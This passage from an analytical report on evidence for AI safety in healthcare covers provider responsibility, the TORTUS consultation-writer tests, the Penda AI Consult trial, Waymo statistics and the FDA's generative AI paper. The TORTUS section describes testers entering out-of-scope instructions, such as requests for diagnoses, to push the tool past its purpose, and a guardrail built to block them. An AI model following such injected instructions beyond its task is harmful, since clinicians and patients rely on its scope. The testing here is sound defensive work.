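A provider's power to withdraw the model also creates a hazard. Once doctors rely on the consultation writer, a sudden change in the provider's policy could leave a busy clinic without notes. The hospital needs a notice period and a second way of keeping records. A provider that insists on control over use should therefore at least accept the duty ordinary suppliers have to warn customers before cutting them off.

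OpenAI's control over applications also weakens the objection about unknown uses, which the company raised in the same white paper. It could not know before release what people would build, but if it requires each application to follow a use-case policy and audits some of them, it can find out that one of them writes consultation notes. A regulator could therefore require the provider to give everyone general information about the model, and to supply more specific evidence once it has knowingly accepted a customer with a medical use.

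Such a rule could lead providers to ask fewer questions. To prevent that, it would have to cover what a provider should have noticed as well as what it did notice, and lawyers would argue about the difference. A provider with thousands of small customers may honestly miss one that switches from summarising meetings to summarising consultations.

Even with auditing, a provider can't see everything that matters. It sees the requests and the model's answers, but not whether a doctor corrects the draft. In medicine, it may not be allowed to see even the requests, because they contain patients' conversations. Respondents to the British call for evidence insisted that monitoring after a product's release should not give manufacturers and developers inappropriate access to confidential patient data. A provider that promised never to look at such data would protect patients' privacy, but it would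 also give up the ability to notice dangerous uses and have a better excuse for not knowing about them.

### What providers have told the British regulator

The call for evidence asked how manufacturers, healthcare organisations, professionals and others should share responsibility for safe use. This gave model providers a good opportunity to say which evidence they would and would not supply. The call received 238 responses from organisations. The published list of names includes Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and techUK, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These three may still have responded, because organisations could choose not to be named.

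MHRA published a summary with anonymous quotations, not the full responses, so Microsoft's answer is not public there. An unnamed industry organisation wanted responsibility to depend on "who controls what across the AI lifecycle", which is very close to Mozilla's position. If the large providers agreed, they would have to accept responsibility for their models' training data, updates and known faults, because nobody else controls them.

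Industry and patients disagreed more about the law. Among industry respondents, 62% thought existing liability law worked in most cases but left gaps, and another 14% thought it was sufficient. Three quarters of patients and members of the public thought it was unfit for AI.

Two discussions for the Commission show a similar difference. Eight organisations, mostly companies working on AI in healthcare, met at techUK in February 2026. According to the UK government's report on the Commission's research, they would rather have clearer guidance than new legislation on where product liability ends and clinical responsibility begins. Such guidance would help a hospital in a dispute with a product maker, but it would not settle how responsibility is divided between the product maker and the model provider. In March the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, brought together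 lawyers, medical defence unions, regulators, universities and NHS bodies. They discussed developers of foundation models as one part of the supply chain, and warned that clinicians and the NHS could bear most of the financial risk while those further up the chain were shielded from it.

### How chatbot companies write about responsibility

The three providers missing from the British list, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have written a great deal about safety on their own websites. To study how they write about it, De and colleagues searched the sites for seven words, including "safety", "harm" and "responsibility", and started with the top 25 results for each company. Their final collection, completed in July 2025, had 75 documents: 38 updates on policies and other measures, 28 opinion pieces, and nine help or research documents.

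The researchers used critical discourse analysis, which examines how a text's language makes some people's authority seem natural or legitimate. Two of them developed a set of labels for the content and tested it on samples from each company, and one of the two then applied it to the whole collection. Next, they labeled features of the language, such as metaphors, and compared the results across documents.

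The main finding is that the companies spread responsibility widely but left accountability vague. De and colleagues use "accountability" to mean the obligation to explain and justify harms that have happened. The companies described safety as work they share with governments, experts, users and civil society, and they promised tests, committees and safeguards, but they seldom made clear who would face consequences when somebody was hurt.

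In its documents, Google describes companies and developers as the front line against people who misuse AI, but asks governments and civil society for guidance on specific contexts. It expects users not to trust a system's output too much. It also advises governments to change liability law for AI cautiously, and only after thorough research has shown that existing law fails. Each of these positions is defensible, but someone who received a wrong dose could not learn from them which company owed her an explanation.

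The companies also compare AI with older industries. Anthropic cites the continuous monitoring of radiation at nuclear power stations and the flight tests of new aircraft to argue that AI needs evaluations too. De and colleagues think such comparisons make the companies look like the natural guardians of a dangerous technology. The comparison could also count against the providers, because named organisations in those industries must produce particular evidence, and a general commitment to safety would not be enough to get an aircraft certified.

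Mozilla also wanted companies to share responsibility, but it assigned each task to one of them. In the documents that De and colleagues describe, the companies share the goal and mostly leave the tasks unassigned. A product maker can hold a supplier to a promise to do a specific task, for example by asking for its record of the training data, but has little use for a promise to share a goal.

The study has clear limits as evidence about providers' conduct. It is openly critical of the companies, and its method depends on interpretation, so other readers might judge the same passages more kindly. It also doesn't compare them with companies in another industry. Makers of cars or medicines may be equally vague about blame on their public websites, since few companies publicize when they could be held liable.

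The researchers also considered including Microsoft, but left it out because most of its documents were written for business customers. That made sense in a study of what the public reads. But those business documents are the ones that matter to a product maker, and a provider may commit itself to much more, or much less, in a contract or technical manual than in a blog post.

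## Do test results on a model carry over to a product in use?

Even with all of its model provider's test results, a product maker would still need to know which ones hold for its own product. In a test, somebody chooses the inputs, and usually nobody acts on the answers. In a product, users supply the inputs, other software changes what goes into and out of the model, and people decide what to do with the result. Several studies have measured how one or more of these differences affect test results. Nearly all are about health, and companies with a stake in the outcome ran or paid for some of the most detailed ones.

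### The same answer for different readers

The simplest change is to keep the model's answer fixed and vary only what the grader knows about the person who asked. In *Safe for Whom?*, Manon Kempermann and four colleagues did this with answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and personal finance. The questions were based on Reddit posts and contained no details about the person asking. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation.

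An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, graded the answers on a seven-point safety scale, first for a generic user and then for particular clients. For the most vulnerable clients, the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"), with all three models and on both health and financial questions. For clients of medium vulnerability, the grade fell by about a point on health questions and hardly changed on financial ones. For the least vulnerable, the generic grade was about right or slightly too low. A provider could therefore publish a safety score that was accurate for the average user but much too high for the most vulnerable.

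Users may be able to solve part of this problem by mentioning their circumstances. The researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to each question and collected new answers. They chose the facts from two rankings, one by regular chatbot users of what they would be likely to mention and one by professionals of what mattered most for safe advice. The added facts raised the grade for the most vulnerable clients to almost 4, still about a point below the generic grade. The remaining gap can't be due mainly to users mentioning the wrong things, because the two rankings were similar, with an average of 4.5 of the top five facts in common on health questions.

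The users in this experiment only said what they would disclose, but a frightened person may disclose much less in practice. The experiment also allowed only one message, so it would have given a chatbot no credit for asking about the user's medication before answering.

The AI judge is a bigger weakness, because the researchers did not check its grades against those of human experts. A judge that has read about a client's debts and illnesses might mark down almost any answer. The direction of the effect is believable, but the two-point drop does not measure how much more harm vulnerable users would suffer.

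Giving the model more information may not be enough either. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) introduced U-SafeBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model that already knows a user's profile adapts its behaviour to that user. The models tested performed poorly. Prompting them to reason step by step improved their results, but most remained inadequate for real use. Newer models may do better, but a health chatbot with access to a patient's records would still need a test of whether it uses them.

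### TORTUS in simulated and real consultations

Those experiments used written scenarios. TORTUS AI, which makes the consultation writer discussed at the British workshop on intended purpose, tested TORTUS on both simulated and real consultations. The tests were part of the AI Airlock, a programme in which MHRA works with companies to examine how medical device rules apply to AI. The company wrote its own account of the results for MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026).

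TORTUS drafts its notes from a transcript of the consultation and anything the doctor types into a "context box", such as an observation she didn't say aloud. The company tested two controls. The first, the Context Guardrail, checks the text in the box before it reaches the model and is meant to block instructions outside the tool's purpose, such as a request for a treatment plan. The second, the Shell, is a hallucination filter that compares the draft note with the transcript and the context box, and removes or rewrites anything they don't support.

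The company ran each consultation with neither control, with each alone, and with both. Most of the simulated consultations came from public research collections and had been written or performed by doctors, students and actors. The testers put text in the context box every time, sometimes to push the tool beyond its purpose. In one entry, they asked for the patient's most likely diagnosis and a recommended treatment plan.

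For the real consultations, software re-ran the transcripts in the background while clinicians received their notes as usual. MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Cohort* classes this as "real-world" testing, which it defines as separate from clinical decisions. The results therefore describe drafts and don't show how many errors doctors would have corrected.

TORTUS AI used two measures. It divided each note into passages and counted those with no support in the transcript or the context box. It then used GPT-5.2 to judge whether each unsupported passage could affect a diagnosis, prescription or other clinical decision. If at least one could, the note counted as showing "drift" from the tool's purpose.

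| Controls in use | Simulated notes with drift | Real notes with drift | Unsupported passages, simulated | Unsupported passages, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Both | 10% | 20% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

The Shell worked in both settings but left very different error rates. With both controls on, 2 in 1,000 passages were unsupported in the simulated notes, compared with 11 in 1,000 in the real ones. (The second figure is the precision of 0.989 that MHRA cites, stated as an error rate.) The simulated results were enough to show that the filter helps, but relying on them alone would have meant underestimating the remaining errors more than fivefold.

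Real consultations have more interruptions, more people speaking at once and more background noise than simulated ones. The simulated consultations were also heavily weighted towards infections, while the real ones included many about heart conditions and mental health. The quality of the notes varied much more across real consultations than across simulated ones. TORTUS AI attributes this to differences in the audio, the transcripts, the note templates and what users typed.

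The Context Guardrail significantly reduced drift in the simulated consultations but had no significant effect in 580 real ones. The company says this is because real users rarely try to manipulate the tool. Clinicians typed something into the context box in only 15% of the real consultations, and most of what they typed was presumably ordinary clinical information.

The guardrail may still work in real use. Suppose it blocks nine in ten of the instructions it should, but only one consultation in 1,000 contains such an instruction. A sample of 580 consultations would contain 0.58 of them on average, so the company could easily see none. The simulated test gives some idea of how well the guardrail works when somebody enters such an instruction, while the live test indicates that it hardly improves ordinary notes. A product maker needs both results because the benefit of a control depends on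 how often the problem arises and how well the control deals with it.

The *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (MHRA, 2026) draws a broader warning from this case. MHRA's expert committee thought companies might assume that synthetic or hostile tests were enough, and so prepare their products for rare conditions but miss the ordinary variation between real consultations.

### Two statements about guardrails

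The regulator's programme report seems to contradict itself about these results. MHRA writes in one passage that the Context Guardrail had no significant effect in live use, but in another that out-of-scope performance appeared in about 39% of real notes without active guardrails and in 20% with them.

The company's detailed results show that the two statements are consistent. In the second, "guardrails" means both controls together, and the improvement came from the Shell. With the Shell alone, 17% of real notes showed drift, so adding the Context Guardrail did not reduce drift further.

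One figure still looks odd. The Context Guardrail on its own appears to cut drift in real notes from 39% to 30%, a large change for a control with no significant effect. The 30% may be a misprint. Each note either shows drift or doesn't, so if a share *p* of notes show it, the standard deviation should be:

√(*p* × (1 − *p*))

A share of 30% would have a standard deviation of 0.46, but the case study gives 0.49, which fits a share of about 40%. The other seven shares in the table all match their standard deviations. A true figure near 40% would also agree with the company's statistical analysis and with the share of unsupported passages, which the guardrail barely changed.

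The judge seems to have counted almost any unsupported passage as "drift", on the grounds that it could affect a clinical decision. The 39% and 20% therefore shouldn't be read as how often the tool diagnosed patients. In every row of the table, the average share of passages counted as drift was within about 0.1 percentage points of the share that were unsupported. In one such passage, the tool wrote that the doctor had told the patient to seek help if the symptoms got worse, which nobody had said. A later reader would wrongly think the patient had been warned, but the error is not a diagnosis. In the simulated notes with both controls on, 1% showed drift related to a prescription and 0.3% showed drift related to a diagnosis.

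So the 20% is roughly the share of real drafts with at least one unsupported statement that might matter. The measure also misses some serious errors. It doesn't count omissions, such as a missing allergy, because there is no passage to check. TORTUS AI considered testing for omissions but left this out of the final design. The measure also doesn't count speech recognition errors, because a note that repeats one still matches the transcript.

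### Good advice that clinicians ignored

The TORTUS tests stopped before a doctor read the draft. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied what happened after clinicians saw a model's output in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. They worked with Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the patient's record while the clinician fills it in, but the clinician makes every decision. The tool shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice that the clinician may open, and red for a serious concern that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

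In an early version of the tool, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. Penda's quality team audited the responses in 100 randomly selected cases, rated 85 of them 4 or 5 out of 5, and found no harmful responses. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

Penda then redesigned the tool to run in the background. Most of the problems Penda met had little to do with the model's medical knowledge. At first the tool gave its advice when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to change them. Without a green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming.

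Another problem appeared only after the launch, when many clinicians used the tool at once and its responses arrived too late to help. Penda had to rewrite the software to bring the average response time below three seconds. Penda also prioritized speed when choosing a model, although reasoning models, which take longer to answer, can do better on difficult medical questions. A product maker that chose the model with the best medical test score might have ended up with a less useful tool.

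From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. The tool ran silently for the other half, so Penda could count the warnings they would have received. In the first month, clinicians who could see the red warnings corrected the problem only slightly more often than those who couldn't. Sofi's *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* reports that clinicians at first disregarded more than 35% of critical warnings. Two patients died during the study, and according to Sofi, both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the tool's warnings.

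Penda responded by coaching clinicians, appointing an experienced user in each clinic to help colleagues, and showing clinicians how their responses to warnings compared with their peers'. Clinicians then left far fewer red warnings unresolved. The good results that followed came from the tool and this support together. A clinic that bought the same software but didn't provide the support might see results closer to those of Penda's first month.

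### Fewer errors in the records

A panel of 108 doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. Clinicians with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error avoided in every 14. Sofi adds that clinicians with AI Consult had longer visits, with a median of about 16 minutes compared with 13 for those without it.

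OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors who rated the visits. Random assignment and blind rating reduce the risk that this affected the result, though they don't remove it. The doctors saw only the written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in those records. The largest improvement, 32%, was in history-taking and examination. Some of this may come from clinicians writing down more of what they had already asked and done.

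Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 evaluate visits. It found 22% fewer treatment errors and 19% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group, while the doctors had found 13% and 16% fewer. Relying on the AI judge would have made the tool look better than the doctors' ratings did. This is a good reason to compare an AI judge with clinicians before using its scores in a safety claim. It doesn't prove that the judges in the TORTUS tests or the experiment with vulnerable clients were wrong, because they did different tasks.

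### Better decisions and healthier patients

Fewer errors should lead to healthier patients, but that effect is much harder to show. When Penda called patients after their visits, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients responded.

WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a later randomised trial covering nearly 10,000 visits at 16 Penda clinics. Six Kenyan family doctors graded the notes and judged that clinicians with AI Consult made better diagnoses and treatment plans. This supports the earlier finding with a different panel and different backers. The Gates Foundation funded the trial and the health nonprofit PATH sponsored it. But the trial took place in the same network of clinics, so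 it doesn't show that an organisation without Penda's experience would also benefit.

The trial found no significant difference between the two groups in treatment failures within 14 days. ICT&health's *Generatieve AI verbetert besluitvorming in huisartsenzorg* reports that hospital admissions, deaths and patient satisfaction were also similar. Clinicians with the tool prescribed about as many antibiotics as those without it, but chose cheaper ones.

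The tool may still have helped some patients. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told reporters about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The tool showed a yellow warning about his raised heart rate, so she listened to his heart and heard a sign of a congenital defect, which a specialist confirmed. Cases like this are too rare to change the average much. Many patients in primary care recover without treatment, and Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, estimates that a study would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

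The trial found no sign of harm in nearly 10,000 visits, which is reassuring, and the researchers conclude that clinics can safely add AI Consult to their normal work. But the trial was too small to rule out a modest harm, just as it was too small to detect a modest benefit. For now, there is fairly good evidence that the tool improves clinicians' recorded decisions, but its effect on patients' health is unknown.

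### Hiding the output first

A product maker can measure the quality of a tool's output separately from its influence on people by running the tool on real cases before anyone sees the results. Uganda's Ministry of Health and its partners are testing in stages a tool that helps village health workers assess patients with fever, according to *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers*. During the first phase, in four districts, the tool interpreted each case, but the workers did not see its answer. In the second, which will last three months, they will see the answer alongside their own assessment.

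Because the workers couldn't see the tool's answers in the first phase, they couldn't have copied them. Participants in a workshop after four months found very high agreement between the workers and the tool, but the organisers have published no figures. Agreement also doesn't show that either was right. If workers change their minds in the second phase, it will take an independent diagnosis to tell whether they are correcting their own mistakes or adopting the tool's.

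The first phase also revealed problems that no evaluation of the model would have found. Test supplies ran short, and the tool cannot help without a test to interpret. Devices also performed poorly, and internet connections were unreliable.

A hospital could test a tool that drafts consultation notes in two phases. It could first run the tool silently for a few weeks and compare its drafts with the notes doctors wrote themselves. It could then show the drafts to some of the doctors and measure which errors they corrected. The silent phase would expose patients to very little risk, and the hospital could stop there if the drafts were poor. TORTUS AI's background runs used a similar method, but without the second phase.

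### What a product maker can reuse

A result for one kind of input is easier to reuse than an overall safety score, which depends on the mix of inputs. For example, the hypothetical medical tool's error rate depended on the share of questions that were about dosage.

The maker of a consultation writer might treat four results from its model provider as follows. The figures are invented.

| Result from the provider | What the product maker can reuse | What it still has to find out |
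|---|---|---|
| The model can't explain how to make a nerve agent | The whole result, if the product adds no relevant tools or training | Usually nothing |
| The model writes a wrong dose in 1 of 1,000 drafts | A first estimate, if the transcripts are similar | The rate on a sample of its own consultations |
| The model resists 9 in 10 instructions to go beyond its task | An estimate for similar instructions | How often users enter such instructions, and in what form |
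| Doctors rate the model's summaries as accurate | Evidence about the quality of the text | Whether busy doctors find the remaining errors |

Bad results carry over more easily than good ones. If a model invents a warning to the patient in a simulated consultation, the product maker should assume that it will do the same in real ones. If it invents nothing in 500 simulated consultations, it may still invent something in a real one where three people are talking at once. However, a product may perform better than its model does alone. TORTUS's filter removed about two thirds of the unsupported passages from real notes, so testing the model without the filter would have made the product look worse than it was.

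How people respond to the output always needs a new test, and one test before launch isn't enough because their responses can change with use. At Penda, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid the errors it looked for. With a consultation writer, doctors may instead check the output less carefully over time, as delegates at the British workshop noted. MHRA suggests monitoring how long clinicians spend reviewing the output and how much they edit it. These are only indirect signs, since a doctor who makes no changes may have read a perfect note carefully or may not have read it at all. Testing whether doctors catch planted errors would help to tell the two apart.

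## How much evidence does a given harm require?

A maker that tests its own product has to decide how many cases to check. A few hundred can show that an error is uncommon, but showing that it is very rare can take tens of thousands, even if the product never makes the error during testing.

### What a test without failures shows

Suppose a consultation writer gets the dose wrong in a share *p* of notes. Testers check *n* notes, which are independent of one another and typical of real use. The chance that they find no wrong dose is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

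(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is lower. A clean run of 300 notes supports an upper limit of 1 in 100, and a clean run of 30,000 supports 1 in 10,000.

The full claim about the consultation writer was that it puts a wrong dose into the record in no more than one in 10,000 notes that mention a dose. To support this directly, testers would need 30,000 such notes, filed after a doctor had read them, without a single wrong dose. A product ten times better than the claim, with one wrong dose in 100,000 notes, would still have about a one in four chance of failing this test. Testers could allow for one wrong dose by using about 47,000 notes, or two by using about 63,000.

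The safety case for the consultation writer avoids most of this work by splitting the claim in two. The model must write at most one wrong dose in 1,000 drafts, and doctors must correct at least nine in ten of those errors. Finding no wrong doses in 3,000 drafts supports the first part. If testers plant 30 wrong doses and the doctors find them all, that supports the second. This approach assumes that doctors catch the model's own errors as readily as planted ones, an assumption that the test of 30,000 filed notes would not require. It also gives less confidence, because each of the two limits has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, which leaves only about 90% confidence in the combined claim.

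### Which trials count

The *n* in the formula counts only trials of the kind the claim is about. Suppose 1% of the 30,000 notes came from consultations with children, whose doses often depend on their weight. The testers then have only 300 trials for children, so they can claim only that the tool gets a child's dose wrong less than once in 100 notes. The other 29,700 notes don't help, because the tool could be excellent with adults and poor with children. If a hospital wants to use the tool on a children's ward, the testers can collect more notes from consultations with children.

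Repetition can also inflate *n*. If testers run 300 scripted consultations 100 times each, they have 30,000 drafts but only 300 consultations. They will learn a lot about how much the tool's output varies on those scripts, but not much about how it handles a patient who mumbles or changes the subject.

A trial also counts only if somebody would have noticed a failure. A product maker might report a million notes without a complaint about a dose, but if nobody compared the notes with the recordings, the number of trials that count could be close to zero. An AI judge can reduce the work of checking, but it makes errors of its own. If the judge catches a share *s* of the wrong doses, a clean run supports a limit of only 3/(*s* × *n*). With a judge that catches half, the testers need 60,000 notes instead of 30,000, and they also need evidence that the judge catches half.

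### Driverless cars

In medicine, the hard part is usually checking whether an AI system made an error. Serious failures in self-driving cars are easy to notice, but they are so rare that driving enough to measure their rate takes years.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. The United States then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they did no worse, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. The formula gives the same figure:

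3 ÷ (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone, because existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles.

Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer if the improvement is small. RAND put the distance for a 20% improvement at 5 billion miles, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). A rough calculation shows why. Over *M* hundred million miles, human drivers would have about 1.09*M* deaths and cars that were 20% safer about 0.87*M*. The gap between the two has to be larger than chance could easily produce:

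0.22*M* > 1.645 × √(0.87*M*), so *M* > about 50, or 5 billion miles

By then the safer cars would have been involved in about 43 deaths. Testers can't measure a small improvement in a rare harm until the harm has happened many times.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, almost the distance that RAND calculated. It reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers on similar streets. That is about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of 95%. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap this large. The reduction in crashes with any injury was 82%.

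The evidence is much thinner for some individual cities. Waymo's figures show no serious-injury crashes at all in three of them, and the company gives the reduction in each as 100%. Applying the 3/*n* limit to its mileage separates the three:

| City | Driverless miles | Human drivers' serious-injury crashes per million miles | Highest rate consistent with Waymo's clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
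| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 0.35 |

In Los Angeles, the fleet's record is clearly better than that of human drivers, and in Austin it is just good enough to show an improvement. In Atlanta, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers could have had the same clean record by luck.

At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's full 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would barely show that Waymo was no worse. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. The same miles therefore provide strong evidence about serious injuries but very little about deaths alone.

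These are Waymo's figures about its own product, though they rest on crash reports it must file with the federal government. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, made its own comparison using about 50 million of Waymo's earlier miles. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the IIHS found 81% fewer crashes with injuries than for human drivers, close to Waymo's own result. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

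### The FDA's two axes

Developers cannot test every product as extensively as driving a car 275 million miles before selling it, so regulators ask for more evidence where an error could do more harm. The most detailed recent proposal for generative AI in medicine is the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that the agency released on 18 August 2026 and is collecting comments on until 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it does not set out what evidence the agency expects.

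The FDA would place each function of a product on a grid. One axis is what the function does. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels: giving information without directing anyone, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. The other axis is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Lenz compares the first axis to the probability of harm, since an error is more likely to reach the patient when fewer people can catch it, and the second to the severity of harm.

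The severity of a possible harm can outweigh the system's autonomy. In examples reported in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low on the grid, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high, even though the system only gives advice in both cases. A system that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below one that autonomously starts stroke treatment with clot-dissolving drugs.

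The FDA has not placed the office assistant, the consultation writer or the health chatbot. A plausible attempt might look like this:

| Function | What it does | If someone relies on a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Office assistant summarises a meeting | Gives information | Limited harm |
| Consultation writer records a dose | Gives information, which a doctor checks | Possibly severe |
| Consultation writer adds "probable iron deficiency" | Close to directing the doctor | Moderate, or severe if it hides another illness |
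| Health chatbot explains a cholesterol result | Gives information to a patient | Usually limited |
| Health chatbot advises on chest pain | Directs the patient | Severe |

Two of the products appear twice because the FDA assesses functions rather than whole products. A chatbot's place in the grid can also change during a single conversation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the agency's concern that a tool may begin with general information and become more directive. The FDA is also considering whether functions for patients carry more risk than the same functions for professionals, since patients may be less able to judge an answer.

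The chest pain example also shows why one error rate may not be enough. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the FDA is considering harm from sending too few patients to hospital and from sending too many. A chatbot that fails to send a patient to hospital may delay his treatment, but one that sends too many people there causes anxiety and unnecessary care, and they may stop trusting it. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would pass any test for missed emergencies. Testers therefore need a sample of emergencies, a separate sample of harmless complaints, and a maximum error rate for each.

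The grid has important gaps. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA does not say how much testing each region would need, how the regions correspond to the existing risk classes, or which functions count as medical devices. The last gap could leave the consultation writer outside the grid, because Innolitics thinks documentation tools may not be medical devices under the FDA's paper.

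### From benchmarks to patients

The FDA's proposed testing resembles how medicine assesses doctors, who sit exams and then work under supervision. The first part is benchmarking, or running the product on standard sets of test cases without patients. The law firm Wilson Sonsini emphasises that the FDA wants to assess the finished device as people will use it, with its prompts, filters and screens, and not the foundation model alone. This is close to the view that only a product in a stated use can be called safe.

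The ten elements Innolitics lists for benchmarking include recognising emergencies, staying within the device's scope, calculating doses by weight or kidney function, and giving consistent answers when someone rephrases the question. Expressing false confidence about contested information would count as a safety failure, as would refusing too often. Benchmarks are good at covering many kinds of input, but they usually have too few cases of each kind to show that the error rate is low. For example, a device that gets all 150 weight-based doses right has only shown an error rate below about 1 in 50 for such doses.

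The second part is clinical confirmation, which can take five forms:

1. A retrospective evaluation runs the device on past patients' real data.
2. In shadow deployment, the device works on current cases with its output hidden, as in the first phase of the Ugandan pilot.
3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients.
4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the device's output on real cases.
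5. In a prospective study, researchers decide in advance what to measure and then follow patients as people use the device. Some of these studies are randomised trials.

A later form of study isn't always better for a rare harm, although Innolitics describes the five forms as increasingly rigorous and increasingly risky for patients. A group of hospitals could run the consultation writer in shadow mode on 30,000 notes in a few weeks and learn how often it writes a wrong dose, but not whether doctors correct the errors. A prospective study of 600 consultations would show how doctors behave, but would probably contain no wrong doses if the tool wrote one in every 1,000 consultations. The trial of AI Consult in Nairobi had the same difficulty detecting effects on patients' health, even with nearly 10,000 visits. To rule out a severe harm, a product maker may need a large shadow run to measure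 the tool's errors and a smaller study to see how doctors use it.

The FDA does not think that every device needs a prospective study, and it has asked how makers should set sample sizes. Lenz expects sample sizes to be the main difficulty with these methods, which she otherwise considers reasonable and familiar. She also criticises the FDA for not discussing how a maker should decide what a device with varied outputs has to achieve. Her criticism seems right to me, because a tester can calculate the sample size only after somebody has chosen the error rate to rule out.

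### Better than whom?

One way to choose the acceptable error rate is to ask how well people do the job now. MHRA reports that in the British sandbox, some members of its expert committee thought automated transcription should make fewer than one error in 100. Clinicians acknowledged that they could not guarantee more than 99% accuracy themselves. A hospital that demanded much higher accuracy from software might reject a tool that was more accurate than its own staff.

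The figure needs a unit before anyone can test it. One error in 100 words would allow three errors in a 300-word note, whereas one wrong note in 100 would be a far stricter standard. The clinicians also said that people can often judge an error's severity only afterwards. Experts in the sandbox therefore preferred a measure that combined the frequency of errors with their severity.

Comparing a system with humans also changes how large the test must be. Suppose doctors are known to make an error in one note in 100, and a company wants to show that its tool makes 20% fewer errors. As in the calculation for driverless cars, the tool has to make about 43 errors before the difference is clear. Because these errors are much more common than road deaths, this takes about 5,400 notes rather than 5 billion miles. If the doctors' error rate is uncertain, testers have to measure that too.

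Wilson Sonsini describes comparisons with several alternatives that the FDA is considering, including a panel of qualified clinicians, clinicians in everyday practice, and the care that a patient would get without the device. That care could be a doctor working unaided, a long wait for a specialist, or nothing. A patient with symptoms at midnight may have no doctor to ask, so even a mediocre chatbot could compare well with no care. But if the same patient would otherwise have called a telephone helpline, the chatbot would have to be as good as the nurse who answers. The maker has an interest in choosing the weaker alternative.

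There is a similar dispute about Waymo, which mainly compares its cars with all human drivers in the same areas. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), critics object that this compares new cars with expensive sensors to a fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, and mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect of its cars on the roads as they are. To judge how well the cars avoid collisions, it also uses a stricter model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard. It can't calculate a comparable crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

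A city that wants fewer injuries should compare the system with the drivers it has now, while an engineer asking whether a crash was avoidable should compare it with an attentive driver.

Matching doctors' error rate is not quite enough for a tool used in many hospitals, because one model can repeat the same mistake in all of them at once. The tool's maker also needs a way to notice such a mistake and stop it quickly.

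### Severe harms and large numbers of users

The accepted rate should fall as severity rises, and the number of trials rises as the rate falls. The rates in this table are invented, but the trials follow from them:

| Error by the consultation writer | Accepted rate | Trials needed, with no failure |
|---|---|---|
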